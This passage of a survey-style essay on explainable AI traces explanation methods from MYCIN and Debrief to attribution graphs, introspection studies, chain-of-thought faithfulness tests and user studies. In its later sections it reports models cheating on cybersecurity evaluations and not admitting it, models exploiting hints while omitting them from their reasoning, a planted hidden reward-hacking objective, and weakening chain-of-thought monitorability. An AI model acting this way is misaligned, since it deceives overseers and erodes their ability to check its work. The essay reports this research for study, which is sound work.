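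Debrief and these methods both run the system's own decision procedure, so they can show that a fact or component affected the result. Both can also miss such an effect, because removing a fact may change nothing if another fact is sufficient, as may removing a component that has a backup.

The comparison fails because Debrief and patching remove different kinds of things. Debrief could delete the fact that an aircraft was hostile, and its answer could then include the word "hostile". Patching may show that a group of units in the twelfth layer matters without showing what those units represent. Deleting a unit is also harder to define than deleting a fact, because a unit always has some activation, and zero may be an unusual value that disturbs the rest of the calculation. Researchers therefore often substitute an average or a value from another run, and the result can depend on which they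 choose.

One DARPA team, at Charles River Analytics, came close to supplying the named concepts that Debrief's method needed. Gunning and Aha describe its project, CAMEL, in which users supplied concepts from their own field. CAMEL looked for how the network represented each concept, then systematically added or removed the concepts and built a causal model of their effects. It could then explain the network in the user's terms, but only using concepts that somebody had thought to supply, so it could miss anything the network relied on that nobody had a word for.

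### REX and simpler stand-in models

REX, the "reconstructive" explainer, justified an expert system's conclusion with reasoning that the system had not used. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, also builds its explanation separately from the model. To explain why a classifier labels a photograph "wolf", LIME divides the picture into patches and makes many copies with different patches hidden. It runs the classifier on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. LIME presents the patches with the largest positive weights as the explanation.

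Despite this resemblance, the two methods explain a faulty system very differently. In the earlier example, a faulty rule diagnosed hyperparathyroidism in everyone with kidney stones, and REX could have justified the diagnosis with a sound argument about calcium. LIME would have varied the calcium level and, because the diagnosis did not change, given calcium a weight of about zero, which would have given a doctor good reason to be suspicious. To demonstrate this, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. When it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

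LIME is closer to Debrief than to REX because it gets its answer from the behaviour of the system it explains. REX is more like an idea that Gunning's call mentions briefly under model induction, which is to use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" a system's behaviour with plausible explanations. Such a story might be just as convincing when the model is broken.

A stand-in can still mislead. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, points out that a simpler model necessarily works differently from the original, and asks how a user could know that it hasn't left out something important. He suggests letting users keep asking for more detail until they are satisfied, which is close to what Moore and Swartout proposed in 1989. This helps with unintentional omissions but may not help against a model designed to deceive. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed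 in 2020 that a classifier could discriminate by race on real cases but recognise LIME's artificial cases and treat them differently, so that LIME reported a harmless reason.

### Explainable Expert Systems and models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid stand-ins when a decision can seriously harm someone. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts. In one example from the paper, three short rules using only age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial program used by American courts.

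DARPA's planners assumed that more accurate systems are usually harder to explain, although their chart of this trade-off was labelled "notional". By the end of the programme, its managers had seen some evidence that training a system to explain itself could improve its performance.

Rudin and the builders of Explainable Expert Systems agree that explanation belongs in the design. But the expert system's builders entered reasons and derived the program from them, while a readable learned model comes from data. Weld describes one that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It has the form

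y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is the risk score, β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the contribution of one fact about the patient, and each fᵢⱼ is the contribution of a pair of facts. The model had 56 such terms, and a doctor could look at a graph of each one. The graph for age showed risk jumping at 86 and falling after 100, perhaps because doctors treat patients of those ages differently.

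The graph for asthma showed that having the condition *lowered* the risk of death. Doctors would not believe this, and Caruana and colleagues concluded that asthma patients in the data had probably done well because they received quick and intensive treatment. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat urgently could have sent asthma patients home. Because the model was readable, the researchers noticed the problem and could correct it by setting the asthma term to zero or adding a fact about recent specialist care.

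But the model contained no reason, right or wrong, for the asthma term. XPLAIN would have needed a medical fact linking asthma to survival before it wrote any code that used the link. In Clancey's terms, the pneumonia model is like MYCIN's tetracycline rule because everyone can read it but its justification lies elsewhere.

Readable models also need readable inputs. A doctor can interpret a graph of risk against age, but not a graph of risk against the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, which partly solves this problem. But no readable model comes close to what a large language model can do, so anyone who wants to explain one has to study the network itself.

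### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to reconstruct the intermediate steps between a question and a language model's answer, something like MYCIN's history tree. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the units themselves make a poor vocabulary. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the work of some of the model's layers using *features*. There are millions of these, but only a few are active at once. People then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "Texas". To draw the graph for one prompt, the method:

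1. Replaces those layers of the model with the features, and adds a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
2. Fixes the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as it was in the original run.
3. Calculates how much each active feature contributes to every later one. With attention fixed, this is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection.
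4. Removes the weak connections, leaving a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment resembles Debrief's, except that the researchers had to discover the fact before they could replace it.

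The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only part of what the model was doing. Without its corrections, the replacement model chose the same next word as the original in only about half of the tested cases. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph cannot show why the model connected one word with another. It also leaves out inactive features, so, like Debrief, it can miss reasons that depend on something being absent. A label such as "Texas" is a person's interpretation, and the feature may also respond to things the labeller never looked at.

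Incomplete knowledge of a network can still be useful. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the systems that rate models' answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Nobody ran this kind of test, with planted faults, on Debrief. The result does not show how much the network's internals contributed, since the successful teams could also search the training data.

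In 2025 and 2026, researchers could sometimes identify the intermediate steps behind a particular answer and confirm them by experiment. They could not produce a complete record of a large model's reasoning on demand, as MYCIN could for its own reasoning. Even a complete trace would not justify the answer, because an account of how a model arrived at "Austin" would not include the reason Austin is the capital of Texas.

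### The researchers who stayed with agents

Some researchers kept to the original subject, programs that act and then have to explain what they did. Langley, Meadows and colleagues called this "explainable agency" in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2017), published the year DARPA's teams began work. In one of their examples, a computer-controlled ally in a game blocks the player's path, and the player wants to know why. In another, a military robot drops an important goal to pursue a different one, and its commander asks for a justification.

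They wanted an agent to be able to explain, in terms that people use, which plans it had considered, why it chose one of them, what it then did, how events had departed from the plan, and how it had responded. They argued that to do this, the agent must remember its own decisions, including the options it rejected. MYCIN's history tree had recorded rules that failed, but Full Spectrum Command's log had no place for rejected options. The topic later had its own workshop at a major AI conference, where Mueller and colleagues presented their 2021 paper. Winikoff's 2026 work on agents with explicit beliefs and desires continues this line of research.

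DARPA's programme also covered agents. Six of its eleven teams worked on the autonomy problem, and according to Gunning and Aha, the team at the University of California, Berkeley, planned to demonstrate its methods on driving and the strategy game StarCraft II. In his slides, Gunning asked for explanations of high-level decisions, not fine motor control, much as the Army game's explanations had covered platoons' tasks but not how a soldier found cover. But these agents had learned their behaviour, so nobody had given them a "clear building" task with named steps that a log could record.

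Many current agents combine the two situations. A language model working on a long task usually leaves a log of the commands it ran, the files it changed and the notes it wrote. An officer could read this log more easily than the one from Full Spectrum Command, and unlike that log, it often contains reasons. But the network wrote those reasons itself, and they may not be what determined its actions.

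## Can a neural network explain its own behaviour?

After a language model finishes a task, it will immediately answer "why did you do that?" in good English and respond to follow-up questions. Moore and Swartout needed a library of hand-written strategies to get similar behaviour from a program that gave advice on Lisp. They knew where their program's reasons came from, but researchers disagree about where a language model's reasons come from. The model's answer may draw on what happened inside the network, or it may be a plausible reason based on what the network learned from human writing.

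### How a model described its own addition

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study that traced how a model got from Dallas to Austin, includes a case in which the model's explanation did not match the process it had used. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the attribution graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

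The school method is a correct way to add, and a pupil could learn from the explanation. Like a REX explanation, it supports the right answer with steps the system did not take. REX's designers intended this, but the model presented its explanation as a report of what it had done.

In MYCIN, by contrast, a separate piece of code filled English templates from the stored rules, so a different rule in the record would have changed the words the doctor read. In a language model, the network that produced "95" also writes the explanation, one word at a time, and its training determines which words are likely to come next. The network can use its activations from earlier in the conversation, which retain some traces of the addition, but nothing forces it to, and no template ties the content of those traces to the words. It can also produce a good answer without using the traces, because its training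 text contained many explanations of addition.

### Imitation or access

A model's explanations of its own behaviour may be imitations of human ones. Models learn from text in which people account for their actions, and a model that reproduces such accounts will be right whenever it happens to work as a person would. An accurate statement about itself can also come from training alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for a language model, because it learned to say so, not because it examined its own structure.

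The best evidence that models have access to their own workings comes from their reports of facts they couldn't have learned from human text. Lindsey describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two versions of GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, so they must have got the information from changes that training made inside them.

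Even so, a model might know its habits without knowing what happened on a particular occasion. A soldier can be right that he usually waits for the perimeter to be secure, and still be wrong about why he waited this time. Song and colleagues found that models predict the outputs of similar models well, and predict their own no better than this similarity would explain. Lindsey concludes that a model has special access to the concepts it has learned, but that such experiments do not show that it examines its own processing.

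### Planting a clue

Hint tests check a model's explanations of particular answers. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue pointing to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the clue almost certainly influenced it, so the researcher knows part of the true reason for the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions the clue.

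The explanation in these tests is usually the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This is more likely to be a record of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses the text it has already written to produce the rest. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023. In some prompts they arranged the worked examples so that the positions of the correct options followed a pattern, and in others they attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but the cause did not appear in their reasoning.

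Since then, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write out long chains of thought. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, described the clue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint and reported lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When Chen's team trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

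Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. They answered 498 questions with and without hints, and switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. A model's size was a poor guide to its score. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

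| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to consistency or to respect for an expert.

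These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 has received very different scores in three studies, including 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judges used different criteria. The criteria made a large difference for the professor hint. The 53.9% comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3%, presumably because the models often mentioned the professor without presenting his opinion as their reason.

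Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords, and found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the prompt asked the models to select one option, which gave them little reason to explain their choice. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not find out about the hint.

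### Whether leaving out the clue makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A network's calculation is spread over a huge number of units, so a few sentences cannot describe all of it. Reasoning that omits the hint could still correctly describe other parts of the process.

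To test this, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. If *n* responses switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor hint, one small model reached nearly 90% when *k* was 16, while two others stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in data tags or in marks beside the options, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three.

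The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because checking more responses makes finding a mention more likely even if mentions occur at random. If 2 of 10 responses mention the hint, the chance that a random five of them include at least one mention is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Zaman and Srivastava rely more on the contrast between kinds of hint, which suggests that models can put some influences into words much more readily than others. However, a user normally gets one response and cannot tell whether it is complete.

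Their other experiment is more convincing. They selected reasoning that did not mention the hint and separated two ways in which the hint could have affected the answer:

- *Directly*: add the hint to the question, but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it.
- *Through the reasoning*: leave the hint out of the question, but insert the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was there.

With the professor hint, the second change made the hinted answer significantly more likely in all three small models. The written reasoning had therefore helped produce the answer, rather than only justifying a decision already made. But a reader of that reasoning would not have learned that the professor's opinion had shaped it.

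MYCIN's answers to WHY were also incomplete, but a doctor could fill the gaps by typing HOW, because the missing facts were in the record. Asking a language model further questions is a less reliable way to fill them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models denied that a question contained any hint while using the hint to answer it.

A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but if the hint is a puzzle that it must solve first, it may need to write out the steps, which makes the hint's influence harder to leave out. Arav Dhoot's case study on hint-following and concealment reports this effect in eleven models. Written reasoning is therefore most trustworthy when the model needed it to reach the answer.

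### Asking about real misconduct

The hints in these tests are artificial, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked models about things they did unprompted. It gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, with 475 test runs each. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five cheated. Some, for example, looked up answers online or worked around restrictions on their network access. When the institute asked them afterwards, they both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

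That figure combines two abilities, describing an action accurately and judging it to be cheating, and a model could do the first without the second. The institute does not think the models were trying to deceive. Their written reasoning did not supply the missing information, because some models wrote hardly any for that step. Investigators relied on manual review and a second language model acting as a monitor. Likewise, an officer reviewing a simulated battle could learn more from the log than from a soldier who described his own actions unreliably.

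### Planting a thought

Hint tests compare a model's explanation with its behaviour and do not examine its internal state. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, changed the internal state of several Claude models and tested whether they could report the change. The experiment had four steps:

1. Record the model's activations when it reads "Tell me about dust", and subtract its average activations for the same sentence with other words. The difference is a pattern that roughly represents dust.
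2. Explain to the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to its activations while it responds. In control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model gives a coherent response, reports an injected thought, identifies the concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the word.

The last condition matters because an injected pattern can make a model produce text about dust, and the model could then infer the injection from that text. Lindsey wanted to know whether the model's report drew on information inside the network instead.

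Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the patterns at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never reported an injection in 100 control trials. The patterns did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general bias towards yes does not explain its reports. These results are good evidence that the reports sometimes depended on the model's internal state, since the model could not have identified the word Lindsey had chosen just by repeating learned phrases about introspection.

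In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean was calm. The concept had affected its words without the model reporting the influence. In successful trials, the model often described how the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details. When Lindsey injected random patterns, the model noticed 9 out of 100, but there was no visible order to the words it gave for them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same ability, scores noticing an injection separately from identifying it.

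The test also helps the model by including a description of what to look for. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary "why?" question. Lindsey showed the model an unrelated sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the answer. This time the model tended to say that it had meant the word. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word did not have this effect, nor did injecting the pattern for "bread" after the answer.

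The model had evidently used a trace of its earlier state to decide whether it had meant the word, which was the kind of access that the sceptics doubted. But when it accepted the word, the same response included a made-up explanation for why bread had come to mind, although the real reason was that Lindsey had put it there.

### Training a model on its own reruns

Models may be able to learn to explain themselves accurately, even if they do not by default. Training them requires correct explanations, which are hard to find. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) got these from experiments. In one task they gave a model a multiple-choice question with a hint, then removed the hint and ran the model again, much as Debrief removed a fact and reran the simulated pilot. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the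 hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

In a second task, the copy had to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of the original model's activations. The table shows how often each explainer got both parts of its prediction right for the model Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
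| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of test cases, but the answer changed in about half of them. Training greatly improved its predictions, and a copy of Qwen3-8B learned more from the same kind of examples than a different model of similar size did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it.

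A third task, describing which texts activate a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B, weakens this conclusion slightly. A language model graded the descriptions out of 100, giving 76.2 to those from Llama-3.1-8B itself, 77.0 to those from the earlier Llama-3-8B, and 70.3 to those from Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The advantage may therefore come more from similarity to the target than from introspection. Song also used similarity to explain models' ability to predict their own outputs.

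Strictly speaking, the trained copy describes the original model rather than itself, because training changes the copy's weights and leaves the original as it was. Unlike Debrief, it predicts the result of a rerun without carrying one out. Its answers therefore take little compute, but they are not guaranteed to be right, and Li and colleagues recommend checking them by experiment whenever the stakes are high. The training covers only questions that researchers already know how to answer by other means, such as "Would you have chosen B without the hint?" Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers to "Why did you drop that part of the task?"

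The results still count against the strongest form of the imitation view, which holds that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. *Introspective Coupling*, the 2026 work on models that learn to describe their own behaviour, also provides evidence against this view. Under the right conditions, what a network says can contain some information about its workings. But in the hint tests and the questions about cheating, models often failed to report what had influenced them or what they had done.

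### Reasoning that a model does not need to write

For now, the chain of thought is the most useful self-explanation for people supervising AI agents, because it often reveals a plan before the agent carries it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in it alongside other safety methods but warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that leading models could rarely control what their reasoning contained, even when asked to, an encouraging sign that they would also struggle to hide anything in it.

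By the end of the year the outlook was worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out any steps than earlier models could. They are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty doing this consistently in very long texts.

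Wang, Low and colleagues looked for the causes in a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning, and that some changes in network design also increase this ability. Later training can give models more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but Wang and colleagues expect reasoning to become less revealing as models improve.

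This threatens the best reason for trusting written reasoning, that a model had to write out any steps it could not do internally. As models do more steps internally, fewer influences have to appear in the text. MYCIN's record did not have this weakness, because the program stored every rule it tried, however easy the case. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

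## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Most builders of explanation systems assumed that a good explanation would help whoever received it, and few tested this. The trials of Debrief and the Army's evaluation of Full Spectrum Command did not settle the question. Researchers have since tested explanations on thousands of people, with results that depend on what they measured. People say they want explanations and often accept advice more readily when it comes with one, but on average their decisions improve very little.

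### What doctors said they wanted

In 1980 two Stanford researchers, one of them MYCIN's original author, asked doctors what they would expect from a program that gave medical advice. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports answers from 146 doctors. Eighty-five had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing and made up 90% of the doctors on the course. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors who had not registered.

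The doctors rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). The table shows the top three and the bottom three.

| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions to doctors | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
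| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The demands did not differ noticeably between surgeons and other doctors, or between those who knew about computers and those who did not. After the course, which researchers who built such programs had taught, the average demand rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order stayed the same. (Only half of the participants filled in the second questionnaire.)

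Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. That may be true, but the doctors never had to choose between an accurate program that explained nothing and a less accurate one that explained itself, so their answers do not show that they cared more about explanation than about accuracy. Those who disagreed that a program should *never* make an incorrect diagnosis may just have thought that perfection was too much to ask. The doctors were also rating programs in general, without trying one, and asking for an explanation on a form takes no effort. The survey is good evidence that these doctors wanted explanations, but it could not show whether they would use them or benefit from them.

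### Twenty auditors and three kinds of explanation

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested whether explanations changed people's minds. In a laboratory, twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three kinds of explanation: a trace of its steps, a justification for them, and an account of its overall strategy. MYCIN's WHY command provided the first, and Clancey had found that it lacked the other two.

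The explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification was the most effective at changing the auditors' attitudes. This supports Clancey's and Swartout's case against relying on a record of steps alone. However, the experiment had only twenty participants, and it measured changes in belief, which can be for the worse.

Ye and Johnson expected the result to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. Persuasive explanations are also especially dangerous in those fields. An auditor who accepts a bad conclusion because its justification is convincing may not discover the error for years, if ever.

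### Why acceptance can look like a benefit

Suppose a program advises a doctor on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right about 80 of them. The doctor cannot tell good advice from bad, and accepts 70% of each. She gets 56 answers right by accepting good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice, 62 in total. If the program adds persuasive explanations and she then accepts 90% of each, she gets 72 + 2 = 74 right.

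Her score has gone up by 12, but she is no better at judging the advice. She would have scored 80 by simply accepting all of it. If the program had been right only 40 times, the same explanations would have lowered her score from 46 to 42.

An experiment that uses an accurate program can make explanations look helpful when they only persuade people to accept the program's advice. To find out whether explanations help people judge advice better, researchers have to report separately how often people accept correct and incorrect advice.

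### The DARPA user studies

DARPA's programme tested explanations on far more people than anyone had before. Turek, the programme's manager at the time, put the number at about 12,700 in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments. The other 10,800 worked on their own, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. DARPA first planned to test the teams on a common set of problems, but decided it would learn more from a wide variety. This makes it hard to use the studies to rank the teams' explanations.

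The participants preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Turek adds that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Turek presents these as general lessons, without effect sizes, so it is hard to know how large the benefit was or how often it appeared.

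Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that looked for a collapsed lung in medical images and explained its answers by showing similar examples. Radiologists who saw these explanations were better at predicting the system's answer than at telling whether the patient had the condition. The explanations had evidently taught them something about the system, which is useful when deciding whether to rely on it. But understanding the system doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, so a study that measures only understanding may provide little evidence about the effect on patients.

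Another team, at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on image classifiers that an attacker had "poisoned" so that a hidden trigger in a picture would make them give a wrong answer. Its tool let a person generate altered pictures, spot what might be the trigger and test it. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors. This is the programme's clearest evidence that explanations help with debugging, which was MYCIN's original use for them, but it compares people using the tool with automated detectors, not with people who lacked the tool.

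Explanations of a drone's choices were less successful. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes displays that marked risks on a map to help people interpret flight plans. The researchers tested whether people who saw explanations of past decisions could learn to judge for themselves which of two drones was better for a mission. The explanations had only a small effect. Stefik and colleagues came to think that people would benefit more from receiving explanations before a decision.

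Participants' preference for explanations is weak evidence that the explanations help them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which volunteers, standing in for academics, matched conference papers to suitable reviewers. Some volunteers saw highlights produced by popular explanation methods. Most of them thought the highlighted information was helpful, and they became more confident, but they made significantly worse decisions.

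### How much an explanation adds to the advice

When people do better with an AI that explains its advice than with no help, most of the improvement may come from the advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which people classified something, separates the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. It measures the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary from person to person.

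| Comparison | Participants | Average improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the first effect would move an average person to about the 70th percentile of the group without help, and the second to about the 54th percentile of the group that got only the advice.

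Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, for example from an unclear procedure for assigning people to groups. Explanations added 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed which facts had influenced the answer, gave similar examples, or described what would have changed the result.

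Explanations do help with some tasks, despite the average result. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a 2025 re-analysis of earlier experiments, finds that all three types of explanation it examined reliably improved people's decisions when they had to detect deception. People were not very good at this task on their own, so an explanation could tell them something they did not already know. This fits Turek's observation about difficult tasks. It also suggests that designers could sensibly start by testing people on a task without explanations, then choose explanations that supply what they missed.

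### When the explanation is an argument

Most of the explanations in these experiments were charts, highlights or examples. Language models can write a fluent argument for any answer, which is closer to what REX did and may be more persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic, and so rely on the AI too much.

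*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models explained another system's predictions with varying degrees of persuasiveness. In this task, the explanations did not meaningfully improve people's average accuracy, or how well their confidence matched it. They did make people rely on the predictions more, but reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and less predictable.

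A second experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had more favourable results. People received advice from an AI that used several types of data, either as one recommendation or broken down by data type. The experiment measured how often they followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points for the single recommendation and by 3.8 points for the broken-down version. Participants did not become measurably worse at overriding wrong advice, so the explanations seem to have done little harm. But the paper warns that the gain is not evidence that people had learned to tell right advice from wrong.

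These results are hard to reconcile with Turek's lesson that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. One likely reason is that a heat map over the wrong part of a picture can expose a mistake, as it did when LIME highlighted snow, whereas a text written to support an answer usually leaves out the evidence against it.

People might do better with the underlying evidence than with explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's verdict with explanations of its uncertainty, and gave a third group only a numerical measure of uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly chose the evidence as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had seen an explanation. They found explanations most helpful when the AI was correct or very confident, which is when they least needed them. Those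 who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence. The study does not show whether explanations encourage reliance or whether people who already trust an AI see no reason to look beyond its explanations.

### Judging an explanation by what people learn

Clancey had found that MYCIN's explanations could teach GUIDON's students little. Forty years later, in *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Clancey and Hoffman (2021) argued that researchers on explainable AI should learn from intelligent tutoring systems, which also use AI to help people solve difficult problems. Tutoring researchers had already learned a great deal about explanation and run into many of the same obstacles.

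The main lesson is that a tutor's explanation has worked if the student can afterwards solve a problem that he or she could not solve before. By this standard, the explanation of the officer's idle squad in the training game would have worked if her next plan sent the security squad by a shorter route. It would not matter much whether she liked the explanation, or even whether she could repeat it.

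Few experiments have been designed to detect this kind of benefit. Haag excluded experiments that gave the explanation only after a task, to help with the next one, because they were not comparable with the rest. The small average effect therefore estimates how much explanations help with the decision at hand, and provides little evidence about what people might learn from them over weeks of use.

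Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which re-examined 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants have no way to tell which explanations supported bad advice.

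Berger and colleagues compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse when people had explanations but no feedback, and 0.3 better when they had both. Feedback made no clear difference when the advice came without explanations.

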